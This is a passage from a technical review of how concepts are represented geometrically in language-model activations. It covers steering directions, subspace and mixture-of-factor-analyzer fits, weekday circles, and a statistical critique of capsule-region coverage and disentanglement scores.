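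In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) instead count dimensions by the smallest subspace that gives full control. They find a case where one direction is enough, although several distinct ones work. By that standard, the removal results for truth point to one dimension, because a single direction switched at least 98.6% of the answers in every model.

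Behaviour alone also does not identify a direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if adding some vector u has no first-order effect on the output, then the steering vectors v and v + u have the same first-order effect, even if their directions differ greatly. They added random vectors at right angles to v and found little change in how classifiers rated the resulting text for traits such as formality and politeness. In a separate test, however, added vectors as long as v moved the next-word scores between 54% and 105% as far as first adding v had. The classifier ratings did not reflect most of this change, so equal ratings are weak evidence that two directions are interchangeable.

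Inputs that depend on different directions would be better evidence for several dimensions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports such a case for truth in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each score is the probability that a true statement has a higher value along a direction than a false one, measured on facts held out from fitting. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction that combined both kinds scored 0.95 on the negated statements. On 45 pairs of well-known affirmative facts, a single direction scored 0.94 and a full linear probe scored 0.99. On a more varied mix of facts, the gap widened to 0.64 against 0.84.

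These results suggest that the number of directions depends on the range of statements as well as on the model. They come from one independent researcher working with small models, and they mostly show what can be read from activations rather than what changes the model's answers. Still, they show why a cone fitted to three narrow topics is weak evidence about the dimension of truth in general.

### Representational independence

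If r and v are at right angles, removing v leaves the component along r unchanged at that point in the network, but can change it in later layers. Suppose the activation is (3, 2) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 5). If a researcher removes the first coordinate before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 2) and the layer leaves it at (0, 2). The second coordinate is then 2 instead of 5, even though the two coordinate directions are at right angles.

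Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They fitted a direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each in turn and tracked the cosine between the other and the activations across layers. Removing either direction weakened the other's presence in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one from the activations leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer considered. To search for such pairs, they added a loss equal to the squared changes in these cosines, averaged over layers. They found several directions that still affected the behaviour. Directions found later had weaker effects, and removing more directions together had a larger effect. They concluded that several independent mechanisms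 contribute to the behaviour.

The single-direction case can pass this test too. Suppose later layers carry the activation forward unchanged until the end, where the model reads off its component along r. Removing b₁, one of the four basis vectors from the calculation, then doesn't change the component along b₂ at any layer, and the cosine barely changes as long as r makes up a small part of the activation. Removing one, two, three and then all four basis vectors takes away 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the component along r, so the effect also grows with each removal. Directions that pass the test don't interact on the way through the network, but they may still all act through the same direction at the end.

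Concepts don't need directions at right angles to be independent in meaning either. Park and colleagues define angles so that independent concepts have perpendicular directions, but *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) drops that requirement for interventions and allows their directions to overlap. Adding a direction for one concept could then also change an unrelated concept.

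## Fitting subspaces and local Gaussian regions

A concept's samples often vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, which a capsule cannot represent. A subspace fit describes this pattern by treating the samples as lying near a low-dimensional flat surface, such as a line or a plane. It then measures how far each new point is from that surface.

### Fitting a subspace

Given a concept's activation vectors x₁, …, xₘ at one layer, the standard method is principal component analysis (PCA):

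1. Compute the mean μ and subtract it from every sample.
2. Find the direction u₁ of length 1 along which the centred samples have the largest variance. This is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of largest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones.
3. Keep the first k components. The fitted surface is the affine subspace of all points μ + c₁u₁ + … + cₖuₖ.
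4. Project a new point x onto this surface. The distance left over is its residual, r(x) = ‖(x − μ) − Σⱼ (uⱼ·(x − μ))uⱼ‖.
5. Accept x as a member if its residual is below a chosen limit.

For example, the samples (1, 1, 2), (5, 1, 2), (3, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 2) have mean (3, 1, 2). After centring, their squared lengths add up to 10, with 8 along the first axis, 2 along the second and nothing along the third. One component gives a line that accounts for 80% of the variance, and two give a plane that accounts for all of it. The point (4, 3, 2) is a distance of 2 from the line but lies in the plane, while (4, 1, 5) is a distance of 3 from both.

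An affine subspace extends infinitely, so the distant point (1000, 1, 2) also has a residual of zero. Describing a finite region requires limiting the coordinates c₁, …, cₖ as well, which turns the plane into something like a flat disc.

### Why fifty samples always fit

Any m points lie in an affine subspace of at most m − 1 dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. This is because the centred points add up to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others. The 50 samples that Tang and colleagues used for each capsule would therefore fit exactly into a 49-dimensional affine subspace whatever the concept, even if the samples had been labelled at random.

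A subspace fitted to so few samples can describe new samples poorly. Suppose the 50 vectors are pure noise with the same variance in each of 768 dimensions. The 49-dimensional subspace accounts for all the variance of the fitting samples, but on average for only 49/768, or about 6%, of a new sample's squared distance from the mean. Keeping fewer components doesn't help much. The first ten account for about 28% of the fitting samples' variance but only 1.3% of a new sample's squared distance, because PCA picks the directions in which these particular 50 vectors vary most. With so few samples, it is therefore unsafe to keep components until they explain, say, 90% of the variance.

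Adding a component never increases a point's residual, even for held-out points, so choosing the number of components k by the smallest held-out residual always leads to the largest k. The gap between the residuals of held-out positives and negatives at the same k is more informative. If a new component lowers both residuals equally, it probably describes the representation space in general rather than the concept.

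### Circles for days and months

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own axis, could be features that never occur together. Seven points spaced around a circle satisfy neither condition, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the other, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

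Real activations rarely match these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest an irreducible feature.

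Engels and colleagues searched for such features in GPT-2 by sorting the dictionary directions of an SAE into 1,000 clusters of similar directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its directions alone, projected the results onto pairs of principal components, and computed both scores. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each cluster, the points form a circle in calendar order. The ranking is only a moderate success, because they had already found these three clusters by eye, and the months dropped to 105th under another way of combining the scores. The order of the points is more convincing. Seven points placed in random order around a circle would follow the calendar, in either direction, once in 360 cases, and twelve points once in about 20 million.

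To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They fitted a linear map from the activations to a circle, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation, outside the circle's plane, to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

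The linear map needs care for the same reason as the 50 samples. The averages for the seven days of the week usually span six dimensions, so a linear map from the full space could place them on a circle in any order. Engels and colleagues therefore used only the first five principal components. The map still has ten weights to fit fourteen target coordinates, so a good fit is not very surprising. At many layers, the circle also appears in the first two principal components, which is better evidence because PCA does not use the day labels.

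The intervention shows that the plane carries the identity of the day, but not that the model adds days by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" with ordinary base-10 addition, adding six to eight to get fourteen and then converting fourteen to February. The circle could supply the input to this addition even if the model doesn't add by moving around it.

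The space between neighbouring days may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far along an early–late direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

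Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was smallest near the representations of the seven days and larger between them, which suggests seven separate states. They acknowledge that low sensitivity is not a fully reliable sign that a state occurs naturally, and that days are a discrete concept. A continuous concept such as colour might fill its whole curve.

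### Polytopes and random words

In their work on categories, Park and colleagues gave concept vectors a length as well as a direction. After a suitable linear transformation of the model's word vectors, every mammal word should have the same positive dot product with the vector for "mammal", and every other word a dot product of zero. The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish are then the corners of a tetrahedron. A tetrahedron is a simplex, the simplest kind of polytope, with one more corner than it has dimensions. Park and colleagues estimated such vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

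*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same code also produces simplices for five nonsense categories, each made up of about a hundred unrelated words, and for animals when random vectors replace the trained word vectors. This is the same effect that makes 50 samples fit into 49 dimensions. Four points in general position always form a tetrahedron, and the Gemma model has 2,048 dimensions, so finding a simplex gives no information about training.

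The critics made a similar argument about the right angles between levels of the hierarchy. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and the transformation pushes word vectors further towards right angles. In a published reply, Kiho Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and described three that the second version adds:

- With a random parent category in place of the real one, the right angles disappeared, so high dimension alone doesn't explain them.
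- With the word vectors shuffled among the words, the right angles remained. The child category's words were still a subset of the parent's, and this overlap was enough to produce them.
- With the training words split so that the two estimates no longer shared this overlap, the right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

The important control is the last one, which supports the claim that right angles reflect the hierarchy of meanings. Park also objected to a plot in which the critics found "joy" words at right angles to "sadness", because they had not estimated a vector for joy. When he estimated one, the cosine between the sadness vector and the sadness-minus-joy vector was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

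His reply on the polytopes is much weaker. He says that the contribution is defining vectors with a length, from which polytopes follow naturally, but this does not explain why nonsense categories also give polytopes. Neural collapse is a separate reason to expect simplices. According to the survey of earlier work in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Papyan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the representations of each category in a classification network converge to a corner of a simplex at the final layer, and later papers extend this to language models. If so, a test should measure how tightly a category's words cluster around their corner, ideally using words left out of the fit, because the corners are guaranteed to exist.

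### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) uses many small flat surfaces, each with its own centre, because a single one cannot fit samples that lie in several places. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) say in *From Directions to Regions* that they are the first to apply this 1990s statistical model to language models. Their method divides the whole representation space into regions without using concept labels, so someone then has to work out what each region is about.

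The model treats every activation as the result of a random process. First, it picks region k with probability πₖ. Then it draws a short list z of R numbers from a standard normal distribution and computes

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centre, called its centroid. Wₖ is a matrix with R columns, called loadings, which span the directions in which the region varies. The noise ε is independent in each coordinate, with variances given by a diagonal matrix Ψ that all regions share. Each region is therefore a Gaussian distribution with covariance

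Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.

The first term stretches the region along its loadings, and the second gives it some thickness in every other direction. Llama-3.1-8B has activation vectors with 4,096 entries, so ten loadings need about 41,000 numbers per region, while a full covariance matrix would need about 8.4 million.

The density at x is the weighted sum over all regions, p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ), where N is the Gaussian density. Region k's share of this sum is its responsibility for x:

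Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σᵢ πᵢ N(x | μᵢ, Cᵢ).

Suppose two equally likely regions in the plane have their centres at (0, 0) and (5, 3). Both have a single loading (3, 0) and noise variance 1, which gives each a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The first region has a responsibility of 96% for the point (5, 0), even though the second centre is closer, at a distance of 3 rather than 5. This is because a vertical distance of 3 is three standard deviations, while a horizontal distance of 5 is only about 1.6. The best estimate of z in the first region is 1.5, which places the point at (4.5, 0). The model describes an activation by a region and a position within it.

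Shafran and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first ran K-means on 4 million activations, alternating between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. They used the resulting centres as the initial centroids, with equal πₖ, random loadings and a noise variance of 1. They then adjusted all the parameters together by gradient descent to lower the average of −log p(x), which makes the observed activations more likely under the model. Fully random starting values took more steps to converge than K-means (38,880 instead of 28,008) and gave a worse fit. Starting from randomly chosen activations was slightly faster than K-means but also gave a worse fit.

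They trained twelve such models, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region, at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. Even the models with 32,000 regions had an average of about 3,100 activations per region, so the in-sample trap is much less of a risk than in a fit to 50 samples.

The responsibilities in an MFA always add up to 1, so the model assigns even a point far from every region to one of them. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this problem for activations unlike those in the training text. Testing whether a point belongs to any region at all would require setting a minimum density.

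### Broad and narrow regions

Some regions are narrow and contain mostly one word in different contexts, such as "National" in the names of museums, sports leagues and committees. Others cover a broad theme, such as movie genres. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a sample of regions using texts that are likely under each one. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew strongly as the number of regions increased, while in Llama most regions remained broad even with 32,000. The labels seem reliable, since three human annotators and the model agreed on all 29 test cases.

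GPT-5-mini also labelled the two ends of individual loadings as semantic or syntactic. Broad regions had more semantic loadings and narrow regions more syntactic ones. These labels are much less reliable, because the human annotators agreed only weakly on them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The data also determine only the subspace the loadings span, not the individual loadings, because rotating the loadings within that subspace leaves the covariance unchanged. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this but still interpret single loadings, whose exact directions depend partly on the random starting values.

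### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

An MFA describes most activations with two parts, a centroid and an offset within the region, whereas an SAE adds up many dictionary directions. Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with each method and measured the share of the parts' total length that came from interpretable parts. The share was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for the SAEs.

The two figures come from different tests, however. For an MFA offset, human annotators judged whether the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours that was absent or weaker among the farthest points. For an SAE direction, a language model judged whether an existing written description matched the context. A meaningful SAE direction can fail this test if its description is poor. The gap is large enough that MFA is probably easier to interpret, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

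A decomposition is also less useful for interpretability if its parts don't add up to the original activation. Shafran and colleagues' measurements of this are mixed, although they write that SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately in every setting. With 32,000 regions, the MFA had a larger mean squared error than the SAE at Gemma's layer 6 (0.800 against 0.592) and Llama's layer 22 (0.045 against 0.038), but a smaller error at Gemma's layer 18 (4.477 against 4.595) and Llama's layer 8 (0.004 against 0.023). Something may have gone wrong with the SAE at Llama's layer 8, because even K-means with only 1,000 centres had a much smaller error there (0.007).

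### Locating variables

Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the regions and loadings isolate quantities that the models use. They used two sets of tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. RAVEL contains questions about the continent, country or language of an entity, and MCQA contains multiple-choice questions in which the model has to track the position of the right answer. A method has to find the part of the activation that holds the relevant variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answer as predicted.

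The table gives accuracy in percent. DBM and DAS both learn from labelled examples. DBM learns which coordinates to change, and DAS learns a whole subspace. DBM also chooses among the parts that MFA and the SAEs find, so their scores involve some supervision too.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
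| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA outperforms the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five, and it slightly outperforms DAS on the two continent tasks. On MCQA it scores far below DAS, and for Llama it also scores below plain PCA. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs with 25 to 250 regions, smaller than the ones described above, and reported results for the best settings. They trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training data, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text, so part of MFA's lead over the SAEs may come from its training data.

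Two further experiments tested simpler models. One used centroids alone, without offsets, and the other used a single factor analyzer covering the whole space, without separate regions. In Gemma, both did about as well as the full MFA on RAVEL, so RAVEL is little use for deciding whether local regions matter. On MCQA, also in Gemma, centroids alone reached 39% and the single factor analyzer reached 35%, compared with 80% for the full MFA. This is the best evidence in the paper that regions and their local subspaces are both necessary.

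### Steering towards a centroid

Steering means changing activations to push the model's text towards a concept. For MFA, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation x part of the way to a centroid μ, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ. For SAEs and difference in means, they added α times the concept's direction to x. The model continued the phrase "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini graded the continuations from 0 to 2 for relevance to the concept and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either grade is low. For each concept, they tried 15 values of α, with eight continuations per value, and kept the best score.

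With 250 randomly chosen regions or directions per setting, MFA's median score was roughly double that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama (except at layer 8). Using more regions did not consistently improve scores. Telling the model in the prompt what to write about did better than any unsupervised method, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method.

One weakness of the comparison between MFA and SAEs is that each method is graded on its own concepts. The descriptions of MFA regions came from texts with high likelihood under each region, and the descriptions of SAE directions came from a public database. It is probably easier to write something relevant to "movie genres" than to a narrow or badly described SAE feature. Grading both methods on the same list of concepts would remove this weakness.

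### Several regions for one concept

A concept can consist of several separate clusters. In the MFAs, happiness and surprise have their own regions, which lie close together and form a neighbourhood of emotions. To see how common this is, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the models with 8,000 regions and asked GPT-5-mini how many of each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. None did in 39% of cases, so a region's neighbours can't be assumed to belong to the same concept. Shafran and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen regions, which would show how often GPT-5-mini finds a shared theme by chance.

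A single shape around separate clusters includes the space between them. The smallest ball around two touching balls of radius 1 has radius 2, which gives it twice their combined area in the plane and 512 times their combined volume in ten dimensions. If other concepts lie in that space, the shape will include them along with every positive sample. A capsule for "day of the week" has this problem in the plane where the seven days form a circle, because it has to cover the centre as well as the days.

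Context can also widen a cloud. In excerpts of ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same day were scattered around their average by 0.65 times the radius of the circle, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When they swapped in each of the seven days after the same preceding text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the width came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. In this plane, a shape wide enough to hold most of the Monday activations would therefore include many Tuesday ones, although the two are clearly separate within any one context. Adding more regions would not fix this unless they also accounted for context.

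Splitting a concept into several regions also leaves fewer samples for fitting each one. If 50 samples are split into seven clusters, each cluster gets about seven, and seven points always lie in some six-dimensional affine subspace. In the extreme case, 50 tiny regions with one sample each contain every sample used for fitting and almost no new ones. The number of regions, like the dimension of a subspace, therefore has to be chosen with held-out samples, and 50 samples are enough to fit very few regions.

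## Testing a fitted region on held-out samples

Researchers test a fitted region by setting aside some of the concept's positive samples, fitting the region to the rest, and counting how many of the held-out samples fall inside. Counting the samples used for fitting wouldn't test the fit, because every capsule contains them. Researchers also need negative samples, because a region that covered the whole representation space would contain every held-out positive.

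### Coverage, false admissions and disentanglement

Held-out coverage, c, is the share of unseen positive samples that fall inside the region, and the false admission rate, f, is the share of negative samples that do. Tang and colleagues combine the two in a disentanglement score, D = c/(c + f).

If a region contains 45 of 50 unseen positives and 15 of 50 negatives, then c is 0.9, f is 0.3 and D is 0.75. When the test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, D is the share of the samples inside the region that are positive. A score of 0.5 means that the region contains positives and negatives at the same rate, so membership in it doesn't help distinguish them. The score depends only on the ratio of f to c, so a region with c = 0.09 and f = 0.03 also scores 0.75, although it misses 91% of the positives.

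Tang and colleagues tested each capsule on 50 held-out positives and an equal number of negatives. Mean coverage over the 259,636 capsules was 0.943. The capsule count overstates the amount of evidence because there were only about 2,000 concepts. The 1,000 image concepts alone account for 179,000 capsules because each concept has a separate capsule for each layer.

The table gives mean scores for each part of each model except Qwen2.5-14B, which has no reported disentanglement scores. The last column, calculated from the other two as f = c(1 − D)/D, is approximate because it uses averages.

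| Part of the model | Concepts | Coverage | Disentanglement | False admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Image | 0.941 | 0.551 | 0.77 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image | 0.941 | 0.533 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL, image encoder | Image | 0.946 | 0.504 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-VL, language model | Image | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA, image encoder, summary vector | Image | 0.941 | 0.530 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA, image encoder, patch vectors | Image | 0.934 | 0.506 | 0.91 |
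| LLaVA, connector | Image | 0.943 | 0.503 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA, language model | Image | 0.943 | 0.505 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lexical, general prose | 0.950 | 0.786 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lexical, school math | 0.932 | 0.607 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Semantic categories | 0.937 | 0.566 | 0.72 |

Most image capsules barely separate photographs with their concept from those without it. In Qwen2-VL's language model, a typical capsule contains 95% of the unseen photographs with the concept and about 92% of those without it. Labelling problems may explain some of these false positives. A photograph with a very small dog counts as a negative for "dog", and one labelled only "zebras" can count as a negative for "zebra". But most photographs contain no dog of any size, so such cases can't explain a rate of 92%. A flat boundary might still separate the two groups even though the capsule doesn't.

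Disentanglement also varies between layers, which the averages don't show. In several image encoders, it rises sharply towards the final layers. For text, it generally falls with depth, most of all for lexical concepts. This is expected, because every occurrence of a word starts out as the same vector.

### Why coverage is about 94% for any concept

The false admission rates in the table range from 0.26 to 0.93, but coverage stays between 0.93 and 0.95. Coverage varies so little because a capsule fitted to 50 samples should contain about 94% of new positives, whatever the concept is. The 94% figure comes from a short calculation that is not in the paper by Tang and colleagues.

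If we pick one of 51 positive samples at random as the test sample, the chance that it lies farthest from the axis is 1/51. In general, a new sample exceeds the maximum of m earlier ones with probability 1/(m + 1). A cone has only an axis and a span, so it should contain a share m/(m + 1) of new positives. A norm band has two ends, and the new sample can be the longest or the shortest of all, each with probability 1/(m + 1). The band's expected coverage is therefore (m − 1)/(m + 1).

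A capsule applies both limits. If direction and length are independent, the two shares multiply:

c ≈ m/(m + 1) · (m − 1)/(m + 1)

For m = 50, this gives 0.980 · 0.961 = 0.942. The assumption of independence matters very little, because without it the expected coverage is still between 0.941 and 0.961. The lower bound is 48/51, since a new sample breaks each of the three limits with probability 1/51. The upper bound is the coverage of the band alone.

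| Shape | Fitting samples | Calculated coverage | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 25 | 0.888 | 0.878 |
| Capsule | 50 | 0.942 | 0.941 |
| Capsule | 100 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Cone | 50 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| Band | 50 | 0.961 | 0.962 |

The capsule figures in this table come from the experiment with 796 image concepts. Tang and colleagues observe that coverage rises quickly with the first added samples and then levels off, a pattern the formula produces for any data.

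The same reasoning gives the expected variation in coverage between capsules. With 50 fitting samples and 50 test samples, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.046. The reported standard deviation over all capsules is 0.048, so differences between concepts, layers or models can explain very little of the variation.

High coverage is therefore no evidence that a capsule suits a concept's shape. For example, a rule that doesn't use the network could accept any photograph whose file size lies between the smallest and largest among the 50 dog photographs used for fitting. Its expected coverage would be 96%, slightly higher than the capsule's, even though file size has nothing to do with whether a photograph shows a dog.

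Tang and colleagues treat coverage as recall and disentanglement as precision, the share of admitted samples that are true members. They take high coverage to mean that the region generalizes to unseen instances of the concept. Coverage is a form of recall, and the region does contain most new samples from the same source. But the choice of 50 samples and three extreme values fixes that recall at about 94%, whatever the concept.

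### Tolerance limits and the assumptions behind them

Statisticians have studied this kind of guarantee since the 1940s as tolerance limits, which contain a given share of a population. In 1941, Samuel Wilks worked out how many samples it takes to set them without knowing the shape of the distribution. *WilksFormula*, by Lemaitre and Iooss, documents a function that does this calculation. For a single upper limit, 59 samples are enough to be 95% confident that at least 95% of the population lies below the largest sample.

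Tukey (1947), in *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions*, treated regions in several dimensions. His method uses m samples to divide the space into m + 1 blocks, each containing on average 1/(m + 1) of the population. A capsule's three limits cut off three blocks, so the expected coverage for 50 samples is again 48/51.

Conformal prediction, a more recent method for attaching error guarantees to the outputs of machine-learning models, uses the same principle. It assumes that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that each sample's rank is then uniformly distributed, whatever distribution the samples come from.

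The guarantee is an average over many possible fits, so any particular capsule can have higher or lower coverage. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that the probability is taken over the calibration samples and the new case together. A region with three cuts and 50 samples has about an 11% chance of true coverage below 0.9. Such a region would need 124 samples to give 95% confidence that it contains at least 95% of the population.

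If researchers split a concept's samples at random, the fitting and test samples are exchangeable. This does not hold for samples from other sources, such as street scenes when all the fitting photographs are close-ups, or legal documents when all the fitting texts are novels. A drop in coverage on such samples would be informative about the region.

The calculation also treats the axis as fixed in advance, but each fitting sample pulls the axis slightly towards itself, so new samples tend to lie a little farther from it than the fitting samples do. Fraser's *Sequentially Determined Statistically Equivalent Blocks* (1951) extended Tukey's result to cuts that depend on the blocks already removed. This extension doesn't fully cover the capsule, because the capsule's axis also depends on the samples that stay inside.

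The effect should lower coverage, especially for small samples, and the reported results are consistent with this. The cone contains 0.975 of new positives instead of 0.980. Capsules fitted to 25 samples contain 0.878 instead of 0.888. Their coverage is lowest, at 0.852, for LLaVA's patch vectors, where axes fitted to separate sets of samples also differ most.

### Comparing the five shapes

The table gives the results for the capsule and the four simpler alternatives, each fitted to 50 samples, with false admission rates calculated as before.

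| Shape | Calculated coverage | Reported coverage | Disentanglement | False admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.583 | 0.67 |
| Cone | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.578 | 0.71 |
| Ball | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.568 | 0.74 |
| Band | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.514 | 0.91 |
| Box | Near 0 | 0.012 | 0.653 | 0.01 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the ball's coverage is 0.977, although the fit appears to be the same.)

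The box fails because each of its many coordinates excludes some new samples. Each coordinate's range contains 49/51 of new samples on average, so with 768 independent coordinates, the expected coverage would be (49/51)⁷⁶⁸, or less than one in a trillion. Real coordinates are correlated, so a sample that stays within one limit is more likely to stay within others. The reported coverage of 0.012 matches the expected coverage for about 110 independent coordinates. In Tukey's terms, 50 samples provide only 51 blocks, far too few for 1,536 cuts.

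The box nevertheless has the highest disentanglement score in the table. When Tang and colleagues tightened its boundary, the score reached a perfect 1.000 at a coverage of 0.002. A region that admits no negatives but only one positive in 500 is of little use, so a disentanglement score means little without the coverage.

The same problem affects the comparison between the capsule and the cone. The capsule scores slightly higher, and Tang and colleagues conclude that its norm limits modestly improve separation. But these limits also exclude positives, and any region tends to become more selective as it shrinks. A fair comparison would give both shapes the same coverage. Their percentile boundaries make this possible, since q = 100 is the original fit and a lower q gives a smaller region.

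| q | Calculated capsule coverage | Reported capsule coverage | Disentanglement | False admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.583 | 0.67 |
| 95 | 0.851 | 0.855 | 0.620 | 0.52 |
| 90 | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.641 | 0.43 |
| 85 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.673 | 0.30 |

At q = 95, the cone has a coverage of 0.918 and a score of 0.614. Interpolating between this point and the original cone gives a score of about 0.598 at a coverage of 0.943. At the same coverage, the ball scores about 0.588 and the capsule 0.583. The cone and the ball also score higher than the capsule at coverages of 0.855 and 0.769. The differences are small and come from averages over concepts, but they suggest that the capsule's apparent advantage comes from being smaller. The norm limits may still be useful for describing how long a concept's vectors are, but they don't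 seem to be an efficient way to keep negatives out.

The calculated coverages in the percentile table follow from the ranks of the limits. The q-th percentile of 50 distances lies at about rank 1 + 0.49q, so the cone should contain (1 + 0.49q)/51 of new positives and the band 0.49q/51. The close agreement for the capsule is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel. At q = 80, the cone alone contains 0.750 of new positives instead of the calculated 0.788, because moving the axis matters more where many samples lie near the boundary. But the norm limits exclude fewer additional samples than they would if direction and length were independent, probably because samples with unusual directions often have unusual lengths too.

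Tightening the boundary from q = 100 to q = 80 removed about a third of each concept type's positives, but the gain in disentanglement varied by type. Disentanglement rose by 0.061 for image concepts, 0.140 for general lexical concepts, 0.170 for semantic categories and 0.201 for the math concepts. The choice of percentile determines the loss of coverage, but the gain in disentanglement depends on where the negatives lie, so it contains information about the concepts.

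### False admissions and rare concepts

The false admission rate of 0.26 for lexical concepts was calculated for a hypothetical capsule with the average coverage and the average score. The average rate over the real capsules must be higher, because the false admission rate f rises faster as the score D gets lower. Suppose half the capsules score 0.5, half score 1, and all have a coverage of 0.95. A capsule with the mean score of 0.75 would have a false admission rate of 0.32, but the average rate over all the capsules is 0.475.

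The lexical scores seem to come close to such a split. Their standard deviation is 0.225, and the maximum possible for scores between 0.5 and 1 with a mean of 0.786 is 0.247. Many capsules must therefore admit almost no negatives, and many others must admit nearly as large a share of negatives as of positives. This spread implies an average false admission rate of a little under 0.4. Scores fall with depth, which probably explains part of the split, since the same word can have a capsule that admits few negatives in an early layer and one that admits many in a late layer.

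Even a rate of 0.26 is high for a rare concept. If a share p of all samples has the concept, the precision of the region is

pc/(pc + (1 − p)f).

When half the samples are positive, the precision equals the disentanglement score. Now suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text are positive, which is a much larger share than most individual words have. Out of 10,000 tokens, the capsule admits 95 of the 100 positives and about 2,570 of the 9,900 negatives. The precision is therefore 95 out of about 2,670, or about 4%.

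A precision of 50% at this prevalence requires a false admission rate below 1%. A test with 50 negatives can't establish such a rate, because even if all 50 fall outside the region, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 negatives, all of them outside the region.

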